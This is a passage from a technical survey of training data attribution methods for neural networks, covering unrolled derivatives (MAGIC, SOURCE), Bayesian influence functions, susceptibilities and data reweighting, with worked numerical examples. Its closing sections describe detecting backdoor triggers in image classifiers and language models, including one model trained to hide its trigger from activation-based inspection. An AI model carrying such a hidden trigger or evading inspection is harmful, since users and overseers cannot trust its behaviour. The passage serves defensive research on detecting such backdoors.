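| Steps | θ | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
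|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.41 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A training point's influence depends on when training stops. The point (2, 3) has no influence at the minimum, but it has the most influence at all four early steps because it pulls θ up from zero faster than the other points do. The influence of (1, 1) changes sign, because the point pulls θ up at first but pulls it down once θ passes 1.

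The recursion multiplies vectors by the Hessian but never inverts it, and the weights don't have to be at a minimum. If training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian, r stops changing. Setting rₜ₊₁ = rₜ gives Hr = −∇L(z, θ̂), which is Koh and Liang's formula.

The recursion also works when the Hessian is singular. In the two-weight version of the line, f(x) = (a + b)x, gradient descent from a = b = 0 always moves both weights equally. The influence of the point (1, 2) therefore tends to 0.125 on each weight. This split comes from the starting weights, whereas damping gave almost the same split because of its penalty.

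Before convergence, the influence of z depends on whether the other points lose weight when z gains it. In Hampel's mixture they do, and this changes the influence because ∇R isn't zero. After one step, the influence of (1, 2) is then −0.25 instead of 0.50, since at θ = 0 its gradient is smaller in magnitude than the average gradient. To interpret a score from an unfinished run, we need to know whether removing an example makes the updates smaller or shifts its weight to the other examples.

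### Working backward from one output

One forward recursion gives the influence of a single training point on every output. Finding the influence of every training point on a single output takes less computation when done backward. The calculation starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and multiplies it by I − ηHₜ for each update, from last to first. This gives the output's sensitivity to the weights at every step.

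After four steps, the sensitivities of the prediction at x = 4 to θ₄, θ₃, θ₂ and θ₁ are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The direct contributions of (1, 2) to the four updates, from first to last, are 0.50, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.17. Multiplying each contribution by the sensitivity to the resulting weight and adding the products gives 1.69, which is four times the influence of 0.42 on θ. The sensitivities can be reused for the other training points.

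A backward pass through the training run needs the model's weights from every step, in reverse order. Saving them all takes too much memory for a large model. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on had 300,000 weights.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative for much larger models. It uses the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest as needed. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, the derivative also passes through those averages.

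To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. They then computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses across the subsets. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. The best existing method reached 0.25 on the ResNet, and existing methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. They became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

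The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC because it tests predictions of results for one fixed seed. The competing methods, EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK (which compresses gradients by random projection), predict how retrained models behave on average. Still, MAGIC's high scores show that a derivative can predict the results of retraining a deep network if it is computed through the actual training run.

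MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the pass took 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of test images, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage when there are many.

### What an exact derivative can miss

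The exact derivative gives the effect of a small change in an example's weight, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the example. For instance, suppose the earlier model f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ has training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, b halves its distance to 1 at each step and reaches 0.94 after four steps. The derivative predicts that removing the second point would lower b by 0.25, but b would stay at 0 without that point, a drop of 0.94. After ten steps, the predicted drop is only 0.01, although b still depends entirely on the second point.

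Unrolling therefore has the same problem with memorized points as the PBRF. Tests that remove a random 1% of the data may seldom reveal it, because similar examples usually remain.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) makes a related criticism of adding up individual influences. Random removals may not represent important cases, such as deleting many closely related examples, and more computation can't reduce the error of a linear approximation. Gunn's method adds higher-order terms, which raise the predicted drop in the four-step example from 0.25 to 0.63 with two terms, 0.88 with three and the exact 0.94 with four.

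With n training examples, there are about nˢ terms of order s, far too many to store. Gunn instead changes all the data weights at once in a random direction and carries a short polynomial through training in place of each number. The polynomial's coefficients give the higher-order derivatives along that direction. Repeating this for many directions lets one estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples. The results can also be used for outputs chosen after training.

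Keeping the error to at most e makes training, prediction and storage each grow by a factor of roughly 1/e², ignoring logarithmic terms. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Gunn calls this condition stability and finds that it holds in a small set of experiments with a program called microgpt. The condition could fail for memorized points. In the two-weight example, predicting even half of the drop takes about half as many terms as there are training steps.

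### SOURCE: approximating the run in segments

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates the unrolled derivative from a few saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each one. The recursion over a segment of K steps then has a simple solution. Along a direction with curvature σ, it multiplies the gradient of the loss on z by

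(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

In steep directions this factor is close to 1/σ, as in an ordinary influence function. In flat directions it levels off at ηK, because K steps with learning rate η can move the weights only a limited distance. If ηK = 10, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 gets a factor of 9.95 instead of 1,000.

Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives almost the same factor, 9.90. Bae and colleagues therefore see a damped influence function as approximately the one-segment version of SOURCE, with a damping strength that follows from the length of training instead of being tuned by hand. This justifies damping better than the need to invert a matrix does, but it applies only if λ matches the training run.

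When the run is split into several segments, later training partly erases the effect of earlier segments, mostly in steep directions. In the three-point example stopped after four steps, averaging the gradients over the whole run gives an influence of 0.52 for the point (1, 2). Using two segments of two steps each gives 0.44, close to the exact value of 0.42. The ordinary formula at the same final weights gives 0.30.

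Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in their main experiments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation. SOURCE estimates the average effect over different batch orders, because Bae and colleagues regard the effect on any single run as noisy and idiosyncratic.

They tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, retraining on random halves of the data and averaging over repeated runs. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE predicted the retraining results better than influence functions, TRAK and two other methods on every task. When they averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE was still the best on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single training point.

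SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. One test used networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted labels or targets. Another used networks trained on one data set and then on a second, and measured the influence of examples from the first. To apply influence functions in the second test, Bae and colleagues had to pool the data from both stages, whereas SOURCE allows a separate segment for each stage.

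### Sharing backward passes between outputs

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, but a single pass can handle a weighted sum of outputs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the influence on many outputs from fewer passes. They choose weighted sums of outputs, run a backward pass for each, and pair it with a forward pass that shows how the result relates to every output.

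The best combinations depend on the goal. Their MAGE method is designed to reconstruct the full table of influences with the smallest total squared error. Their SPELL method gives the outputs more equal importance so that it can predict how removing data affects each of them.

SPELL had the following linear datamodeling scores for 500 test examples, with 1% of the training data removed. The language model was a small GPT-2-style network fine-tuned on children's stories.

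| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the passes therefore gives about half the score. SPELL beat the other practical methods at the same budget, but it is still a rough substitute for the exact calculation.

A low overall error can hide poor estimates for individual images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 passes, MAGE's overall relative error was 0.45%, but its average relative error per image was 45%. A quarter of the images accounted for over 99% of the table's sum of squares, so MAGE could reconstruct the values for those images almost perfectly and still estimate many of the others poorly.

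### When the training recipe breaks the method

An exact derivative is useful only if the output changes smoothly with the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines don't meet this condition, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. In their experience, it was enough to train the model for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. But the derivative then leaves out the influence of the data used in those first steps.

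The accuracy of these methods also depends on whether they account for the optimizer. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that assume plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. It derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions with retraining after leaving one example out of a single update. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.48 when the method assumed gradient descent and 0.84 with the AdamW version.

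Matching the optimizer wasn't enough at high learning rates. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, whose error grows with larger updates and accumulates over more steps. These scores aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's, because leaving one example out of one update is a much smaller change than removing 1% of the data.

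In the hardest test, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The models learned to solve problems such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3" without having seen that order of operations in training. Lee and colleagues then used MAGIC to score 512-token blocks of training data by their influence on the loss on such problems.

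The calculation overflowed over the full run of the smaller model. The sensitivity grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% with each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers. The sensitivity can grow like this when the curvature is negative. In plain gradient descent, for example, a curvature of −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05 multiply it by 1.005 per step.

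Limiting the size of the sensitivity at each step removed the overflow, but the scores' correlations with the retraining results were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With just 12 removed subsets per run, neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps and differentiated only those steps. They did this at four points in training, from before the model could solve any test problem to when it solved most of them. The median correlations with retraining ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A simpler score that compared gradients at the starting checkpoint had a correlation close to zero in the windows where they tried it.

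Even in short windows, the results depended on the training recipe. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per batch, correlations of 0.57 to 0.94 at 100 steps fell to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. With 64 blocks per batch, the correlation was 0.08, but that window also had more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count. Adding a tiny constant inside AdamW's square root kept the scores finite in a short window. The larger constants tried for full runs prevented the model from learning arithmetic at all.

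A high score on one training recipe is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another. For example, the exact MAGIC results for the language model in Chen and colleagues' study came from only 256 steps of fine-tuning at a very low learning rate. A researcher who changes the run's length or optimizer would need to check the scores against retraining again.

### One run or a distribution of runs

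The seed determines the initial weights and data order. If it is fixed, the output is a function of the data, and the derivative can show how one specific model would have differed if the data had changed. Without a fixed seed, the same data can produce different outputs, so removing an example changes a distribution of outputs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* studies this distribution. It defines the influence of an example as any chosen measure of how the distribution changes when the example is removed. The measure could be the change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

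Suppose training in the three-point example starts at θ = 0 or θ = 3 with equal probability and runs for four steps. It ends at 1.41 or 1.59, with a mean of 1.5. Without the point (2, 3), it ends at 0.78 or 2.22. The mean is still 1.5, but the gap between the two endpoints grows from 0.19 to 1.45. The point has a large influence on the spread but none on the mean, because it makes training converge faster from either start.

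The same thing can happen in a neural network. In a regression experiment in the paper, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. In an MNIST experiment, influence functions identified examples whose removal changed the variance of an output, and retraining confirmed the change.

The paper also attributes the poor results of leave-one-out tests to retraining noise. If removing an example shifts the mean by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 20,000 independent runs with the example and 20,000 without it just to reduce the standard error to the size of the shift.

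### Influence functions as a limit

In the three-point example, the unrolled derivative tends to the ordinary influence function as training continues. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a similar result for losses that may be non-convex. It assumes that the learning rate decays at a suitable speed, that the weights and their responses stay bounded, and that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough. It also assumes that the nonzero curvatures at the minima are not arbitrarily close to zero, and that the gradient of the loss on z has no component in the flat directions there.

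Under these conditions, the response of the weights approaches −H⁺∇L(z, θ̂) plus a movement in the flat directions. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and is zero in the flat ones. The influence function leaves out the movement in the flat directions because it depends on the path training took and may not converge. If training approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, the response is expected to grow without limit.

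The missing part matters only if moving the weights in a flat direction changes the output. In a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the output's gradient had only a tiny component in those directions. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolling correlated at about 0.9.

The theorem relates one derivative to another, not to the effect of removing a point, so the problem of memorized points remains.

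The paper also derives influence functions by assuming that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, which gives lower-loss weights a higher probability. In the limit where this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss weights, moving each of them by the influence function gives the best first-order match to the distribution without z.

### Does one seed say anything about the data?

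A derivative for one seed may reflect that run more than the data. Even in the three-point example, the influence of (1, 2) after four steps is 0.42 if training starts at θ = 0 but 0.05 if it starts at θ = 3. Further training removes this difference because both runs approach the same minimum, but a deep network may not have a single minimum.

Lee and colleagues found that rankings of the same blocks barely agreed between runs. When they changed the batch size, optimizer or damping, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.08, even though scores within short windows could predict the results of retraining well.

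Ilyas and Engstrom reply that people often want to know about a specific model, such as one that has just produced a harmful answer. Gunn also fixes the randomness and considers this definition more useful and more demanding. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that someone who wants to know about the training method in general can average accurate single-model predictions over many seeds to predict average behavior accurately.

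The reply is correct in principle, but averaging could take a great deal of computation. If the scores from any two seeds had a correlation of 0.05, averages over two separate sets of about 76 seeds would have a correlation of 0.8. At three to five training runs per output and seed, each average would take about 230 to 380 training runs for one output. If the true correlation between seeds were zero, no amount of averaging would produce a stable ranking.

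Groups of examples gave more consistent results. Lee and colleagues divided the arithmetic data into four families, including worked examples and lists of single operations. While the skill was developing, these two families appeared about two to three times as often as expected by chance among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. The pattern recurred across seeds and recipes. The scores therefore showed that the model was sensitive to these two families, but not whether either family helped overall.

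Lee and colleagues removed each family in turn and continued training with three seeds. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. Without the single operations, it solved 126. The worked examples used the same format as the test problems, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format rather than the arithmetic.

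## Averaging over nearby weights

Averaging an output over many training runs takes a lot of computation. Another approach averages the output over a probability distribution on the network's weights that favors a low training loss. The derivative of this average with respect to the weight on a training point z in the training loss is the Bayesian influence function. It equals minus the covariance, under that distribution, between the output and the loss on z, so computing it requires no inverse Hessian.

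### The derivative as a covariance

Give each setting θ of the weights a probability density proportional to

exp(−nR(θ)) π(θ),

where nR(θ) is the sum of the n training losses. The factor π(θ), the prior, is a preference among weights that doesn't depend on the data. If each loss is minus the logarithm of a predicted probability, this density is the posterior distribution of Bayesian statistics.

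Let φ(θ) be the output of interest, such as the prediction at a fixed input. Adding ε times the loss on z to the sum multiplies the density by exp(−εL), where L is short for L(z, θ). The average output becomes

E[φ exp(−εL)] / E[exp(−εL)],

where E is the average over the original distribution, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one again. At ε = 0 the numerator is E[φ] and its derivative is −E[φL]. The denominator is 1 and its derivative is −E[L]. The quotient rule then gives

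−E[φL] + E[φ]E[L] = −Cov(φ, L).

Suppose the slope θ in the three-point example can only be 1.1, 1.5 or 1.9, with equal probability. The losses on (1, 2) are then 0.405, 0.125 and 0.005. Giving this point more weight shifts probability from 1.1, where the loss is high, to 1.9, where it is low. The covariance of the slope with the loss is −0.053, so the average slope rises at a rate of 0.053 per unit of added weight.

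The identity is older than its use in neural networks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trace it to Gustafson's 1996 work on Bayesian sensitivity.

The summed loss in the three-point example is 3(θ − 1.5)² plus a constant. If θ can take any value and the prior is flat, the distribution of θ is Gaussian, with mean 1.5 and variance 1/6. With u = θ − 1.5, the loss on (1, 2) is ½u² − 0.5u + 0.125. The covariance of θ with ½u² is zero by symmetry, and its covariance with −0.5u is −0.5/6. The Bayesian influence of (1, 2) on θ is minus the covariance of θ with the loss, which is 0.5/6, or about 0.083.

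The classical weight influence is 0.25, three times as large, because the two calculations use different units. Koh and Liang add ε to the point's weight in the average loss, where each point starts with a weight of 1/n. The calculation here adds ε to the point's weight in the summed loss, where each point starts with a weight of 1. Dividing 0.25 by n = 3 gives 0.083. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1/3 in the average loss and ε = −1 in the summed loss, so both methods predict a change of −0.083.

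### When the output is a loss

The two methods agree exactly on θ, but not on a test loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the Hessian is invertible and the distribution is roughly Gaussian, the Bayesian influence is the classical influence plus further terms. The classical term shrinks as 1/n. The next term shrinks as 1/n² and depends on the curvature of both the output and the loss on z.

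For the test loss at (4, 7), the classical influence of (1, 2) is −0.33 in the new units, but the Bayesian influence is −0.56. The two differ because the training point also narrows the distribution of θ, and a narrower distribution has a lower average test loss. The point (2, 3) has no classical influence because the line passes through it, but its Bayesian influence on this test loss is −0.89. Removing it would leave the average slope at 1.5 but triple its variance.

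A Bayesian influence on a loss therefore reflects both a shift in the center of the distribution and a change in its spread. The prediction is a better output than the loss for someone who only wants to know how the trained network's prediction would move, because the change in spread can dominate the influence on the loss when data are scarce.

### Flat directions

The classical formula inverts the Hessian to calculate how far the weights move in each direction. The Bayesian version instead uses the spread of the distribution over weights, which is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. The identity only requires the averages to be finite, so it can hold at a minimum where the Hessian is singular.

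For example, suppose two training points have losses of ½θ⁴ + θ and ½θ⁴ − θ. Their sum, θ⁴, has its minimum at zero, where the second derivative is also zero. Giving the first point an extra weight of 0.001 moves the minimum to −0.063, a rate of 63 per unit of extra weight. This rate grows without limit as the extra weight shrinks, so the minimum has no influence function. The average of θ under the density proportional to exp(−θ⁴) does have one. The variance of θ under this density is 0.34, so the first point's influence on the average is −0.34.

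A direction along which the loss never changes causes a different problem. In the two-weight line f(x) = (a + b)x, a flat prior would spread the probability over an infinite line of equally good weights, so the total probability couldn't equal one. A prior that keeps the weights near their trained values fixes this. If the prior multiplies the density by exp(−0.05d²), where d is the distance from the trained weights, the influence of (1, 2) on the slope is 0.0826. The variance of a − b is then 20, but this doesn't affect the influence because a − b has no covariance with the loss.

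### Staying near one trained network

A large network has too many possible weights to sample the whole posterior, and users usually want to know about one particular trained network. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a local distribution, with density proportional to

exp(−nβR(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²).

The second term is a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights θ̂, and γ sets its strength. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the training loss counts. They define the local Bayesian influence function as minus the covariance under this distribution. (The exact derivative has an extra factor of β, which is the same for every training point.)

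If the distribution is roughly Gaussian and training has reached a minimum, the covariance matrix of the weights is (nβH + γI)⁻¹. The leading term of the Bayesian influence is then the classical formula with damping λ = γ/(nβ), multiplied by 1/(nβ). In Kreer and colleagues' main experiment on CIFAR-10 images, γ was 10,000 and nβ was 200, so λ was 50, compared with Koh and Liang's 0.01. This conversion is only rough if the sampler also rescales each weight's steps, which Kreer and colleagues found to work better over a wider range of settings.

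Damping this strong can change the sign of a score. In the earlier two-pixel example, a correctly labeled training image was harmful to a test image of the same class, because x_testᵀH⁻¹x was −1.2. Damping raises this value, making it positive once λ exceeds 1.08, so the training image then appears helpful.

Kreer and colleagues found similar reversals on ImageNet photographs when they compared their scores with those from EK-FAC, the standard approximation to the classical formula. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores and harmful according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both scores could be right, because oranges may help a network recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They didn't test this explanation. Their settings for these photographs correspond to a λ of 100, so strong damping could also explain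 the difference.

### Sampling by noisy gradient steps

Kreer and colleagues draw weights from the local distribution by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Starting from θ̂, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/2)[nβ∇R(θₜ) + γ(θₜ − θ̂)] + noise,

where η is the step size, a small batch of training examples supplies an estimate of ∇R, and the noise on each weight has variance η. The gradient and the pull bring the weights back towards θ̂, while the noise keeps them moving. With small steps and a long enough run, the visited weights approximate a sample from the distribution.

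After each step, the researcher computes the losses on the training and test examples of interest at the current weights. This gives each example a list of losses, one per draw, and the covariance between two lists estimates the influence. Computing the losses requires no gradients, and the same method can score examples that weren't used in the SGLD steps.

A large step size biases the result. In the three-point example with β = 1 and no pull, SGLD with exact gradients settles at a variance of 1/(6 − 9η) instead of 1/6. At η = 0.1, the estimated influence of (1, 2) on θ is 0.098 instead of 0.083, no matter how long the run is. At η = 0.01 it is 0.085, but SGLD takes about ten times as many steps to cover the distribution.

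Too few draws make the estimate noisy. For CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used four runs of 100 draws each. With 400 independent draws, two unrelated lists of losses would typically have a correlation of about ±0.05 by chance. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so the actual error is larger, and weak influences are hard to tell from zero.

Researchers often divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives a correlation. This prevents examples with highly variable losses from dominating the list. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the correlation was also more stable for tracking influence over training. But a correlation can't predict the size of a change in loss.

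We can measure an example's influence on a network before the network has trained on it, because the covariance identity also holds for a point whose current weight is zero. In that case, the identity gives the effect of starting to include the point. At an early checkpoint, though, the training loss pulls the distribution away from the current weights. If training in the three-point example stops at θ = 1.0, the local distribution with β = 1 and γ = 6 is centered at 1.25, so the influence describes a model that has trained somewhat further.

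### Tests against retraining, and cost

Kreer and colleagues compared their scores with EK-FAC's by retraining a ResNet-9 with about two million weights on CIFAR-10. They computed both sets of scores from one trained network, then trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets of the images. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

The two methods predicted the losses of the retrained networks about equally well, and both did better than TRAK or a simple comparison of gradients. The Bayesian scores were slightly ahead when the subsets came from a small pool of images, and EK-FAC was slightly ahead when they came from a large pool. The methods scored similarly within each repeat, but the scores varied substantially between repeats, so the experiment is better evidence for a tie than for either small lead.

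In a second test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, on text from Wikipedia. They trained 100 models on random halves of 4,096 sequences. After a wide search over sampling settings, the Bayesian scores had a rank correlation of at best 0.110 with the retraining results, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for comparing gradients. Kreer and colleagues blame poor sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap, but this remains to be shown.

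| Experiment | Agreement with retraining | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | About equal | EK-FAC about 5 times faster |
| Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text | 0.110 Bayesian, 0.221 EK-FAC | Not compared |
| Largest Pythia models, 400 training sequences | Not tested | Bayesian about 100 times faster |

The Bayesian method was much faster than EK-FAC only in the experiment that didn't check the results by retraining. In that experiment, Kreer and colleagues computed the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 test prompts. They first had to fit EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature, using a million texts, and the fitted files for a model with 2.8 billion weights took up 41 gigabytes. EK-FAC can reuse this fit for later queries, so the comparison would be different with many more queries.

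The Bayesian method needs no such fit, but it must compute the loss on every example at every draw. With the 2,000 draws used here, scoring an entire training corpus would take 2,000 passes through it. The method is therefore better suited to studying a few examples in detail than to searching a corpus.

One such use is measuring the influence of individual training tokens on individual test tokens. A single set of draws gives the influence for every pair, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate calculation for each token. In the 2.8-billion-weight model, "She" had a high correlation with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three". These pairs are plausible, but Kreer and colleagues did not retrain this model to check them.

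### Shifting the whole data distribution

A susceptibility measures how an average output responds when the whole data distribution P moves towards another distribution Q. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it for the mixture (1 − h)P + hQ. It is the derivative of the average output with respect to h at h = 0, divided by nβ. The same derivation as before shows that it equals

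−Cov(φ, L_Q − R),

where L_Q(θ) is the average loss on Q. Subtracting R accounts for the weight that the existing data lose. The susceptibility towards Q is also the average of the susceptibilities towards Q's individual points, so researchers can compute it point by point.

If Q puts all its mass on (1, 2), the susceptibility of θ in the three-point example is 0.083. Multiplying by nβ = 3 gives 0.25, the influence function in Hampel's sense. For the test loss at (4, 7), the susceptibility is −0.11, while the Bayesian influence is −0.56. The mixture takes weight from (2, 3), which narrows the distribution most, and this offsets much of the benefit of adding weight to (1, 2).

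The output φ can also be something other than a prediction or the loss on a test example. Baker and colleagues study attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier tokens. For each head, they hold all the other weights at their trained values, vary the head's own weights and record how much the overall loss rises. The average rise indicates how tightly the training loss constrains that head. The susceptibility measures how this average would change if a particular token in a particular context became more common in the data.

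After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues conclude that a head helps to predict the token if its value is negative, meaning that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely. They conclude that the head suppresses the token if the value is positive, meaning that such changes make the token more likely.

### Findings in small language models

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads. They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation across tokens and heads.

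The main pattern was almost the same for all heads and distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, for example by completing an unusual name when its first part appears again.

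Some of the same researchers had identified the induction circuit in this model in an earlier study, so Baker and colleagues could compare their result with it. The separation also appeared in all four independently trained models they examined. A third pattern was related to closing brackets, but its heads matched the known bracket heads less clearly.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer structure in Pythia-14M. They computed the susceptibilities of all the heads to 780,000 tokens in context, then grouped tokens that produced similar responses. They found 510 interpretable groups, such as the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, words that open a sentence, and periods used as decimal points.

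About half of these groups matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard method for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. The autoencoders were trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. The groups also stayed clustered in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they aren't specific to the smallest model. Gordon and colleagues explain the groups with a mathematical argument that tokens should have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons. They can't check this directly because that would require knowing the full distribution of natural text.

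### Choosing training data

Susceptibilities measure how a change in the data would affect chosen outputs. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. They choose a change in the outputs and solve for the smallest reweighting of the data that would, to first order, produce it. They then train new networks on the reweighted data.

In one experiment, they changed the weight on the tokens most strongly linked to the induction circuit and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of zero, the circuit almost never formed. With two or four times the normal weight, it formed earlier. This confirms that the tokens matter for the circuit, although the result is less surprising given that most of them repeat earlier text.

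A more demanding experiment used networks trained to recognize correctly nested parentheses. The training data also fit a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training sequences that should favor one rule over the other, then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. On test sequences where the two rules disagree, the networks trained on the original data followed the nesting rule 31% of the time. Adding sequences chosen to discourage the nesting rule lowered that share to 0.4%, and adding sequences chosen to encourage the rule raised the share to 50%.

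The second intervention worked, but by making the nesting rule much simpler. Wang and Murfet had designed it to make the counting rule more complex, meaning that fewer weights near the trained ones would fit the data well. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. So retraining can confirm that the chosen data had the desired effect without confirming the explanation of why it would.

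Wang and colleagues applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights, built on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models score chatbot answers and tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted ones. They reweighted 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to reduce this bias. On test questions where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On questions where the right answer is longer or more formatted, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

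They had asked for this tradeoff, and they used the same benchmark to choose the weights and measure the result. But the method did more than penalize length, because reweighting by length alone overshot the target and reduced accuracy much more on a second benchmark.

The reweighting also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on one group of safety questions that the chatbot should answer rather than refuse, in cases where the right answer was the longer or more formatted one. Wang and colleagues examined the weights and traced most of this fall to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. A further experiment confirmed the cause.

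In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate grids in which the occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. They used susceptibilities to predict that grids with fewer occupied cells would make this rule easier to learn. They then trained networks on more of those grids, and these networks did learn the rule faster.

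### Detecting anomalous behavior

Bayesian influence can also compare how a network handles different inputs, without retraining. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. They sample weights near the trained ones and record the loss on a new input, using the model's own prediction as the label. They then correlate this loss with the losses on a set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the model is processing the new input unusually.

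Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with several kinds of backdoor. They rated each defense from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for blocking attacks and lower ratings for losing accuracy on normal images. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. The lead was much smaller, 0.63 against 0.59, when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data. They also chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender who hasn't seen the attack couldn't do.

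On language models, Keenan and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a normal one. This probability was at least 0.98 for every backdoor they tried. One model had been trained to hide its trigger from methods that inspect internal activity. The best of those methods scored 0.91 on that model, while their method scored 1.00.

The influence estimates don't need to be as accurate for this application as for predicting the effect of removing data, because the scores only have to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. However, the method requires more computation than checking a network's internal activity, and it needs a set of trusted examples that the model is known to process normally. In a follow-up test, detection got worse only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger rose to 5%.

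### The local average and actual training

Many of these results depend on the assumption that training behaves like sampling from the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Their retraining results are consistent with it, but they tested only a few kinds of data and network.

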